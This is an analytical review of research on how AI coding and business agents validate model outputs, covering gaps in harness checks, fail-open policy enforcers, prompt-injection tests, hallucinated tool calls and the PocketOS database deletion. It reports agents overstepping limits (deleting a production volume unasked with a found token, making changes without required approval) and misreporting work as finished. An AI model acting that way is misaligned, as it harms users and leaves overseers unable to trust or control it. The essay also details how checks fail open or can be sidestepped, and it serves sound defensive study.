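| Verdict | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|
| Partial: the check covers only some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing: nothing in the code corresponds to the constraint | 15% |
| Conflicting: the code permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Misplaced: the check comes too late or is too weak | 4% |

Developers rarely used capability restrictions, the strongest kind of enforcement. Of the constraints that required one, they implemented 25% that way, used a check in code instead for 40%, and relied on the prompt for 8%.

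Weng and colleagues report as their central result that 82% of call sites had some check in code both before and after the call, but only 26 of 492 sites (5.3%) met their whole expected contract. Most of these agents would have passed an audit that counted checks. So would CrowdStrike's validator, because it checked every file before release.

But the 5.3% is a strict measure, because it counts only contracts met in full. Each task that a model call performs had a median of four expected constraints. If a program had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of four constraints, it would meet all four only 66% of the time. At the actual rate of 37%, it would do so 2% of the time. The low share of complete contracts therefore follows largely from the 63% of constraints that were unmet, and adds little information beyond that figure. A fairer summary is that the median call site met a third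 of its contract.

The call sites are also unevenly distributed across the agents. JARVIS, STORM, Agent S and Agent Laboratory have 157 of the 496, almost a third, while Codex has two. This does not appear to distort the totals, since the median agent left 64% of its expected constraints unmet, compared with 63% overall. Individual agents ranged from 33% to 85%.

Developers did not put their best checks where a reply can trigger an action. Call sites whose outputs could reach a decision had a gap rate of 61%, compared with 66% elsewhere, and they relied on capability restrictions slightly less often.

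### Ten ways in which checks fall short

Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps.

| Pattern | Example | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs to the model | Continue does not check the prompt before the call | 330 |
| Unchecked content | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty | 253 |
| Partial format check | STORM can write an empty section into an article | 249 |
| Underspecified prompt | CodeWhale does not tell its routing model to treat the request as data | 242 |
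| Failing open | Gemini CLI approves a tool call when its policy check fails | 146 |
| Unvalidated action | Goose accepts tool names that it did not offer | 138 |
| Check on some paths only | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply with only one of its parsers | 101 |
| Faulty request assembly | PentAGI inserts raw tool output into a prompt | 93 |
| Too much authority | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans | 90 |
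| Check only in the prompt | Gemini CLI trusts a model's report that nothing changed | 43 |

Partial checks are easy to write by accident, because a developer usually has one failure in mind. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes 118 incidents with AI coding agents, 38 of which led to a fix in executable code and 23 to a new or edited written rule. Each check in code blocked only the narrow pattern it described. One was meant to block the command "git reset --hard", which discards uncommitted changes, but it only matched "reset" directly after "git", so the command still ran if an option came between the two words.

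A check can also be correct but cover only one of several routes to the same action. An agent may be able to delete a file through a file tool, a shell command or a plugin, and a confirmation step on the file tool doesn't cover the other two. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) found such overlapping routes in 152 of 157 open-source agents. Of those 152, 93% had approval or authorisation controls and 70% had some form of sandboxing, but developers did not always apply the controls to equivalent routes. Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control was present, not whether it worked, so their high percentages are consistent with the low ones in the study of forty agents.

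### The policy check in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional policy enforcer that asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can answer that the program should allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The enforcer is probably the feature that the documentation of Gemini CLI calls a context-aware security checker, which is off by default and uses a model to write policies based on the user's prompt. In simplified form, the code that Weng and colleagues examined works like this:

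```
policy = the policy for this tool, or an empty policy if there is none
try:
    reply = model(policy, proposed call)
    if reply is empty:           return ALLOW
    if reply cannot be parsed:   return ALLOW
    return the decision in reply    # allow, deny or ask the user
if the request fails:
    return ALLOW
```

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a folder and the policy forbids it. If the model service is overloaded, the request to it fails and the enforcer returns ALLOW. Five of the function's six return paths permit the call, and the function can block it only if the program can parse the model's reply.

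Two later guards would have blocked the call if they had received the checker's error, but the enforcer had already turned it into an ordinary approval. The failure signal was lost at an interface, as it was when Ariane 5's main computer treated a diagnostic pattern as flight data. Here the fault was in the enforcer's report, and the later code correctly relied on what it received.

The damage is limited because the documentation describes the feature as an additional layer, and other protections remain when it fails. But a user who switched it on could still reasonably think that something had examined the deletion. A simple fix would be for the enforcer to pass the error to the two guards, or to return the third answer and ask the user.

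By default, many agents continue with an action when a hook fails. Hooks are small programs that users attach to points in the agent's loop, for instance to inspect each tool call before it runs. Gemini CLI's *Hooks reference* defines what each exit code does. Code 0 means the hook succeeded, 2 blocks the action, and any other code makes the agent print a warning and continue. A Python script that crashes normally returns 1, so a security check that crashes lets the call through. Anthropic documents the same rule for Claude Code, and the guide at claude.nagdy.me describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the action. In Mistral AI's coding agent Vibe, a failed hook produces only a warning unless the user turns on strict mode.

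Failing open is a sensible default for a hook that formats code or writes a log, because a broken formatter should not stop all work, but it is a poor one for a hook that guards against deletion. The agent cannot tell these hooks apart unless the user declares their purpose. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a guardrail for unsafe prompts that has an explicit failOpen field. If the model behind the guardrail returns an error, the guardrail blocks by default, and a developer has to set the field to true to bypass it.

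A check can also fail because it never applies. Gemini CLI puts a prefix before the name of an MCP server and joins that name to the tool's name with an underscore. When it splits them again, it treats everything between the prefix and the next underscore as the server's name. If a server is called "my_server", the program reads the name as "my", and a policy written for "my_server" may not take effect. The documentation warns that such policies can "fail silently". Rejecting these names at start-up would be safer than a warning in the manual.

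In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carried out the click never read the decision. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a design that avoids this fault. A gateway between the model and the agent removes a denied tool call from the model's reply and puts a denial message in its place, so the agent has no call to carry out.

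### From gaps to harm

A missing check matters for security only if a bad reply can get through it and cause something harmful. Weng and colleagues followed the gaps by hand through several stages:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps between expected and implemented contracts | 1,697 |
| Gaps on outputs that a bad reply could exploit | 290 |
| Gaps on the path to harm, where the missing constraint would block or narrow the path | 114 |
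| Separate mechanisms behind those 114 gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that triggered in tests | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms whose original case a code fix stopped | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms that a code fix closed completely | 23 |

The researchers found no security effect for 83% of the gaps. The largest group, 716 gaps, arose before the model replied and did not affect how the program used the reply. Other checks stopped the bad value in 303 cases. These results are a reason not to treat the 63% rate of unmet constraints as a measure of danger.

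The screening's definition of harm excluded 132 gaps because they could only make a run fail or lower the quality of its result. For someone who relies on the result, an unreported error of this kind may be the worst outcome. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and found that the most consequential ones occurred during ordinary tasks, without any misuse. The count of 114 therefore covers only security problems, and the number of gaps that can hurt a user is probably higher.

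Of the 138 unvalidated actions, 23 were on the path to harm, but only one of the 146 cases of failing open was. One likely reason is that the tests looked for harmful replies, which usually have the right form, while failing open matters when a reply is unreadable or a service is down. The screening also excluded gaps that needed a non-default setting, a rule that seems to cover Gemini CLI's enforcer. The low number doesn't show that failing open is harmless, but a developer with limited time should first make sure that the agent carries out only actions it has offered.

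On a standard severity scale, 9 of the 60 mechanisms were critical and 21 were high. Thirty-eight required an attacker, such as someone who controls a web page that the agent reads. A model error alone was enough for the other 22, although an attacker could also exploit 17 of these. JARVIS, for example, chose a tool outside its permitted set in all five repeated runs without an attacker.

Weng and colleagues wrote a patch for each of the 38 mechanisms that triggered and reported all of them to the maintainers. The patches ranged from 1 to 366 lines. Each stopped the original case, and 35 also stopped a variant. Fifteen mechanisms remained partly open, some because the decision required judgement about meaning and others because the program lacked a real sandbox. The researchers designed both the attacks and the patches, so an attacker who studied a patch might bypass it even where their single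 variant failed.

Three mechanisms were also tested with untrusted text labeled as such in the prompt. Two of them had shown an effect without the label, and the label removed the effect in one of those two. Warnings were also weak protection in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), where agents reported a wrong value in 77.4% of the runs in which a check had flagged it.

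### When only the model prevented the harm

The other 22 mechanisms never triggered. In 15 cases, the model declined to produce the harmful value or a safety system at the service running the model stopped it, and no check in the agents' own code was responsible. In three, the model did not make the necessary mistake. The researchers could not complete the tests for the remaining four.

Those refusals provide some protection. When the researchers planted an instruction for the agent OpenManus, the model recognised it in all ten attempts. But ten attempts are too few to rule out a substantial success rate. Even if each attempt independently had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in 20. An attacker can also try more often and with more varied wording.

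All the tests also used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead of the models that the agents normally use. Another model might have refused more or less often, so the 38 triggered mechanisms show what can happen but not how often. Anyone who runs these agents faces the same uncertainty, because many agents let the user choose the model, and a provider can change a model or its safety system without any change to the agent's code. A previously blocked mechanism could then work, and the agent's own tests would still pass if they covered only the code.

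Even a model's refusal can trigger the fault. CodeWhale runs part of a model's reply as Python, without asking the user first, if the reply contains a certain marker. In ten attempts, it never ran the attacker's code, but one of the model's refusals mentioned the marker, and CodeWhale ran two fragments of the explanation as a program. CodeWhale had no check to distinguish a refusal from an approved command.

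## Coding agents that refer to files and modules that do not exist

A coding agent can try to open a file or import a module that doesn't exist, even without an attacker or a dangerous permission. Ordinary code can look up whether a file exists, so it makes sense to check before the call runs. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) counted how often coding agents make this mistake and built a program that catches many of these calls in advance.

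### How often agents assume something false

The survey uses runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, from a collection that the company Nebius published in 2024. In each run, the agent tried to fix a reported problem in a Python project. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per problem, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. Software picked out the calls that produced an error. Two researchers independently judged whether each of these calls rested on a false assumption about its environment, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 such calls, or 7.9% of all the tool calls, and named them hallucinated tool calls.

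| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with at least one false assumption | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Such calls per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Share of all calls | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The failed runs had about 30 calls each, compared with 16 for the successful runs, so they had more opportunities for mistakes. The difference between the two groups is much smaller per call. The survey therefore doesn't show that false assumptions cause many of the failures.

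| What the call got wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| Path given to the file editor | 36.2% |
| Other file, path or working directory | 7.2% |
| Module or package to import | 24.5% |
| Function, class or other name used in code | 17.5% |
| Arguments of a tool | 12.7% |
| State of the editor, such as no open file | 2.0% |
| Version of a package or of Python | 0.04% |

About 85% of these mistakes concern existence, 13% the form of the call and 2% state. None concern authority or intent, partly because the survey considered only calls that produced errors. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file gets no error if that file exists.

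To measure the harm from faulty commands, Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with one. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually ran the command correctly, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 30.3%, it never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 steps and failed the task. These results may overstate the harm, because an agent that is already struggling with the task is also more likely to abandon a command. The episodes also exclude errors reported by the harness, which make up half of all mistakes.

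### Checking one import before it runs

The detector, StateMirror, runs in the harness after the model proposes an action and before the action is executed. Suppose an agent proposes a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`, which should load something called `DVC` from the Python package `dvc`.

1. **Normalise the action.** StateMirror converts shell commands and structured tool calls into one format, which records the working directory, the arguments and any Python code. If a command runs a script, StateMirror reads the script's source code.
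2. **Extract the conditions.** It parses the code into a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the grammatical parts of a program. From the import statement it derives two conditions, or predicates: importable(dvc) and symbol_defined(dvc, DVC).
3. **Probe the repository.** Without running or changing anything, it looks for the package and finds it. It then reads the package's `__init__.py`, which determines what the package offers, and finds that this file neither defines DVC nor imports it from elsewhere.
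4. **Report the mismatch.** The second condition is false, so the model receives a warning that names it. Without the check, the script would have stopped with an ImportError.

Shan and colleagues define the set of violated conditions as

H(a, s) = {p | p ∈ φ(a), ψ(p, s) = false}

where a is the proposed action, s is the state of the workspace and harness just before it runs, φ(a) is the set of conditions that the action assumes, and ψ is the probe that tests a condition. In the example, φ(a) has two members and H(a, s) has one. An action counts as hallucinated if H(a, s) is not empty.

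The conditions in φ(a) are preconditions in Meyer's sense. StateMirror derives them from the call, using general rules about what each kind of operation needs, so they are not written by a programmer for this call. For example, reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one usually requires only that its parent directory exist.

### Why an undecided check lets the call pass

Some conditions cannot be settled without running the code. For instance, a script may build a path from a variable or create a function only at runtime. StateMirror fails open in such cases, leaving out a condition if it cannot work out the values involved and treating a condition as true if the probe cannot decide.

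Failing open is reasonable here because a false warning can do more harm than a missed bad call. When a bad call gets through, Python or the shell usually reports the problem and the agent loses a few steps. But an agent whose good call is blocked may give up a correct plan, and in the survey good calls outnumbered bad ones by almost twelve to one. Gemini CLI's policy enforcer also fails open, but a call it lets through unchecked might delete a folder.

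When StateMirror has permission to block calls, it blocks a call only if the action needs the missing item, such as a file to be read, and not if the action is meant to create it.

### What the detector catches and misses

Shan and colleagues tested StateMirror on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Of these, 1,401 rested on a false assumption and 1,107 did not. StateMirror's precision, the share of its warnings that were right, was 0.940. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of bad calls caught), was 0.817. These two figures determine the recall:

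R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.817 × 0.940 / (1.880 − 0.817) ≈ 0.72

More than a quarter of the bad calls, 390 of 1,401, therefore passed. The probe was responsible for only 13 of these misses. In 201 cases, StateMirror failed to extract the condition from the code or command, often because the condition depended on a library function's arguments or a command's options. In another 87, it lacked a file it needed. Working out what a call assumes is evidently harder than testing the assumption. Following imports two levels deeper caught eight more bad calls but added eleven false alarms.

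Recall was lower on calls from successful runs, at 0.532. Many of the errors on these calls involved temporary files or attributes of objects that exist only while a program runs.

The alternative to fixed rules was a language model that judged each action before it ran.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 81.9% | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Judge: Qwen3.7 Plus | 60.8% | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
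| Judge: Kimi K3 | 61.6% | 0.565 | 16.8 s |
| Judge: Codex 5.6 Sol | 57.4% | 0.587 | 14.5 s |
| Extracting conditions and assuming they are all false | 59.1% | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

F1 is a poor measure of the judges here because 56% of the test actions were bad. A program that flagged every action would have an F1 of 0.717, higher than all three judges. Its accuracy would be 55.9%, and the judges' accuracy was only slightly higher. The judges also received only a summary of the repository and could not open its files, so the comparison mostly shows that a checker needs access to the facts. A judge that could open files might be more accurate, but it would still add seconds to every call.

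### Fewer wasted steps, but no more solved tasks

In a live test on 385 tasks, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings without blocking anything. The action failed after 46 of those warnings, so they were about as reliable as on the benchmark.

Shan and colleagues next took 475 runs of SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.8. StateMirror had found a call worth blocking in 79 of them. The researchers replayed each of those 79 runs up to that call, blocked it, showed the model the warning and let the agent continue.

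| Average per task | Warning only logged | Call blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739 s | 623 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

The model proposed a replacement in 78 cases. Of these replacements, 73 removed the false assumption and 66 ran without an error. The agents saved about three steps, which is credible because it matches the median number of steps needed to recover in the survey. But they solved no more tasks, probably because they would have seen the error a moment later anyway. With 79 tasks, the test could also have missed a small increase or decrease in success.

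The saving is also smaller when averaged over all 475 runs than within these tasks. It is about 16,000 tokens per run, or roughly 2% if the other runs were about as long. That is enough to justify a check that takes milliseconds and uses no tokens, but the check makes the agent more efficient rather than safer.

### Training a model to ask or decline

Searching the repository cannot show that the user forgot to name a destination, or that none of the available tools suits the request. Developers can instead train the model to notice these problems itself. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests this ability with 3,652 questions. For each one, the model chooses whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it cannot help. A direct answer is always wrong, because without a tool the model would have to make it up.

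Ross and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two ways. They trained it to imitate correct responses, and they trained it on pairs of responses to prefer the right one over the wrong one. In half of the pairs, the right response was a tool call, so that the model would not simply learn to avoid calling tools.

| 8B model | Right choice on When2Call | Calls a tool when it has none | Correct calls on a separate test |
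|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool training | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% |
| With correct responses added | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| With preference pairs | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Imitation training made the model too cautious and worsened its ordinary tool calls. Preference training avoided this in the 8B model but not entirely in a 4B model, whose score on ordinary calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The gains may also be smaller outside the test, since Ross and colleagues generated the training and test questions with the same procedure.

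In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the When2Call data to train a small reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and is rewarded for right decisions. The training reduced calls to invented tools from 41.5% to 5.7%. But unsupported direct answers rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, so the model replaced some invented tool calls with invented answers. Its score on a test of longer tasks also fell, from 52.9 to 39.4, because it had become less likely to use tools.

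This training also made the model about as confident in its wrong decisions as in its right ones. The overlap between the two distributions of confidence rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, which would make it hard for a harness to ask the user only when the model is unsure. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for the decision by

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

where m measures how much less probable the model finds the wrong response than the right one. If it finds them equally probable, m is 0 and c is 0.5, while m = 0.2 gives c = 0.88. With this reward, the overlap was 35.3% and the share of right decisions rose from 69.4% to 80.8%. Invented tools fell less than before, to 17.8%, but unsupported answers dropped to 5.1%.

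Larger models also often proceed when they shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or tool, that made it wrong to proceed with one of them. To pass, a model had to complete the sound task and decline or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models passed 67% of the pairs with a missing tool but only 51% of those with a missing detail. Being good at completing tasks did not make a model better at declining them.

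An agent can also notice a gap and still fail. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool result had shown it to the model. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a similar result for booking agents whose simulated customers left out details. Telling the agent which details were missing recovered only 1.5 percentage points of success, and forcing it to ask once recovered 4.5. Prompting it to ask again made no clear difference, but training added 16.8 points. StateMirror's warnings worked much better, with agents correcting 95 of 100 faulty calls in a controlled test. This is probably because a coding agent can find the right file name by itself, while a booking agent has to ask the customer.

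### Whether reasoning makes models invent tools

Many agents now use models trained to reason in writing before they act. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Trap* that this training increases invented tool calls. They wrote requests for 296 tools and withheld the tool each request needed, leaving the model with no tool or an irrelevant one.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Invents or misuses a tool: none available | Invents or misuses a tool: irrelevant one available | Reward on tool tasks |
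|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning model after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training on mathematics problems, without any tools, also raised the rate. An instruction to use only the tools provided barely helped, lowering the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Preference training helped more but made the model somewhat worse at using tools.

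The comparison between direct and reasoned calls is the best evidence that reasoning matters, since the data, the reward function and the other training settings were the same. But the reasoning model also learned much more from training, as its higher reward shows. It may have invented more tools because it had learned more thoroughly that calling tools leads to reward.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, examined 58 sources for evidence of the broader claim that better reasoning makes models less factual. They found no source in which a single change both improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability under matched conditions. They stress that this leaves the question open and does not show that reasoning is harmless. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests factual errors rather than tool calls, reports that GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8–5.0% however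 much it reasoned.

The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more than the reasoning. Their model also reasoned before acting, yet reinforcement learning made it invent far fewer tools, because the training included cases where a call was wrong. Other developers now train on such cases too. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a scheme in which, when no call is appropriate, the model receives a reward of 1 for making none and 0 for making any. *ASTRA* (2026) describes adding irrelevant tools during training so that the model must learn to reject them.

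A model may already contain some of the information it needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports training a simple classifier on six models' internal activations to predict whether a question required a tool. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using it to steer the models' responses removed 38% of tool calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The study looked at unnecessary calls to real tools, so its results may not apply to invented ones.

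Training is most useful when the user has left out information that a tool call needs. If the user never named a city and the model fills in "Paris", the value is valid, so no lookup can expose the guess. The harness can catch an invented tool by comparing its name with the list of available tools, however the model was trained. For files, training can at most teach a model to check first, since it cannot supply the current contents of a particular folder, such as whether reproduce.py exists there today.

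### When a condition changes after the check

Checking first can still fail because a condition can be true during the check and false when the tool runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can happen when two agents work in the same folder and each tries to save its results without overwriting anything.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Checks that notes.md does not exist, which is true | |
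| 1 s | Generates its next call | Creates notes.md and saves its results |
| 2 s | Writes notes.md and erases B's results | |

Agent A checked the right condition, got the right answer, and completed its write without an error. A more accurate check at 0 seconds would not have helped.

The remedy is to make the check part of the operation. In Python, `open("notes.md", "x")` creates a file only if it does not exist and otherwise raises an error. The operating system checks for the file and creates it in one indivisible step, so another agent cannot create it in between. If another agent has already created the file, the first agent gets an error and can choose another name. For changes to an existing file, the editing tool can require a checksum of the text that the agent read and reject the edit if the file no longer matches. This is reliable only if nothing else can write to the file between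 the comparison and the edit.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) found that 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks for agents contained a step that relied on an earlier reading of something that could change. Its main remedy was to combine the reading and the step that relies on it into one tool call, so that the model generates no text between them. In a messaging environment, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Together with a rewritten prompt and an automatic monitor, it reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. The monitor was the weak part, since it recognised only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the model's own plans.

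Even a gap of 0.07 seconds gives another agent time to act between a fused tool's read and its write, unless the service that holds the data performs both steps as one. StateMirror has the same limitation, although its probe usually runs only milliseconds before the action. During a ten-minute test suite, another process has plenty of time to delete a file that the probe found.

Agents that operate web browsers are especially exposed because they don't control the page, which can change between the moment an agent decides to click and the click itself. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on this kind of problem in agents, one of which demonstrated it in ten open-source browser agents. The browser tool can check that the button is still the one the agent chose, but only the website can ensure, when it accepts the order,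 that the price has not changed.

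## A coding agent that deleted a startup's database

When a coding agent makes a false assumption about a file, it usually wastes a few steps. But on Friday 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, took about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. Railway, the hosting provider, carried out the agent's call because it named a real storage volume and included a valid credential.

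### From a routine task to the loss of the data

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), which Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, posted the next day. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

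The table covers the incident from that point on. A volume is the storage where a database keeps its files, and an API token is a secret string that a program sends to show that it is allowed to use a service.

| Step | What happened | Unmet precondition | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Two credentials did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume | The user wants a deletion | The model, by asking |
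| Credential | The agent searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file | PocketOS issued the token for this purpose | The harness, by limiting which files the agent can read |
| Call | The agent sent a deletion request to Railway's API | The token's owner approves, and the volume holds no production data | The harness, the token's scope or Railway's API |
| Loss | Railway deleted the volume at once, and its backups disappeared too | The customer has a copy that this call cannot affect | PocketOS and Railway, when they set up backups |
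| Recovery | PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old | The customer knows which copies exist and how to get them back | Railway |

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway later did recover it, and both Railway and PocketOS confirmed this, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

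### Where the accounts differ

Railway published its account on its blog, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab and Crane agree that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, which nobody had told it to do. They also agree that the token had far more power than its purpose required. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes.

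Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively "root", with unlimited access. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and says that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. But he concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint is partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. Only a separate sign-in method for third-party apps offers finer permissions.

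Crane relied on Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet the API was working as documented. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The employee said the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard.

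Some press reports introduced errors. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, not strictly in a test environment. According to Crane, the task was in staging, and the agent reached production only through the token it found.

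Neither company has explained why an agent working in staging sent the identifier of a production volume. The two environments may have shared the volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong one.

### Why the call passed

The part of the request that caused the deletion was short:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

This is GraphQL, a language for requests to an API, and "mutation" marks a request that changes something. A schema for the operation can require a volume identifier of the right type, and the agent supplied one. The full precondition for a safe deletion has at least four parts:

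1. The identifier refers to an existing volume.
2. The token permits its deletion.
3. The volume belongs to the environment in which the caller means to act.
4. The owner wants the data deleted.

Railway's API required only the first two, which were true. The last two were false, assuming the agent meant to act in staging, and the API could not have detected this from the request.

Authority was the hardest of these to judge from outside, because it could mean either what the token permitted or what PocketOS had delegated. Railway could read the token's permissions, which allowed the deletion. PocketOS had delegated only the management of domains, but only the people who had created the token knew of that limit.

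The environment would be easier to check. Railway could require a second argument that names the environment the caller assumes it is changing, so the agent would have had to write "staging" next to the identifier. The schema alone would not catch the mismatch, but the API could compare the argument with its own record of the volume and reject the call. This check would not stop an agent that correctly identified a production volume and wrongly decided to delete it.

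### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and Tech.co calls it an apology, although the passage Crane quotes contains no apology.

The reply is weak evidence of the cause. The model generated it from a conversation that already included the deletion and a question that called for an explanation. A language model can write a fluent explanation of an earlier call whether or not it matches the process that produced the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* also advised caution about details from the chatbot. A log of the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the text it generated before the call would be much better evidence.

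Others can check the rules that the reply cites, and Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. One rule prohibits destructive git commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program for managing versions of code. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a git command, so a program that enforced the rule exactly as written would still have allowed it.

### Valid calls that leave the wrong records

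PocketOS is a single case, but Microsoft has measured how often agents leave the wrong data behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a test environment with 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and requests for access to internal systems. Each task starts from a fixed set of records. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes the records through tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, regardless of the route the agent took. Every model attempts every task 20 times.

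Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. By the end, the booking's list of special requests must contain this preference, and the support ticket must be marked solved. One agent told the traveller it had added the request, but the list was still empty.

The opposite fault is closer to what happened at PocketOS. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for this change, but Qwen3.8-27B made it without approval in 15 of 20 runs. It also refunded money and marked the ticket as solved. The tools accepted the change because they did not enforce the policy.

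| Model | Successful runs | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.2% of runs, but the number of tasks it solved on every attempt was also 241. Even the best models in these tests therefore failed more than half of the tasks at least once.

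For GPT-5.4, the 128 tasks that the model solved in all 20 runs are 25.25% of the total. Li and colleagues also report 30.62%, which is an estimate of how often the model would succeed 20 times in a row. They calculate it by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power and averaging the results. A task that the model solved in 19 of 20 runs therefore adds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 to the sum, even though the model failed it once.

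Most failures would have been hard to spot from the conversation. Twelve models made 121,680 attempts, of which 79,853 failed. In 67% of the failures, the agent had changed at least one record and presented the task as finished in its closing message, and its last tool result contained no explicit error. The database showed that 43% of the failures included a change the task did not call for and 25% lacked a required one.

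An error could have appeared earlier in the run, so not all of these failures were silent throughout. Li and colleagues sorted failures by type and found that an average of 80% contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an employee who could read an admin panel asked for permission to change things in it. The tool denied this because the employee already had access, and the agent did not file the new access request the policy required.

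In about 10% of failures, the agent left no such error unresolved but made a wrong change. These failures are the clearest evidence that valid calls can produce the wrong state. The share of failures with a wrong change is probably higher, because the researchers counted runs that also had an unresolved error only under errors.

The tasks are synthetic and the simulated users cooperative, so real companies may see different rates. ThinkingBox also includes the correct final database for every task, an advantage that a company lacks. PocketOS could not have specified the correct final database for routine programming, but it could have stated part of the postcondition, for example that work in staging must leave production unchanged.

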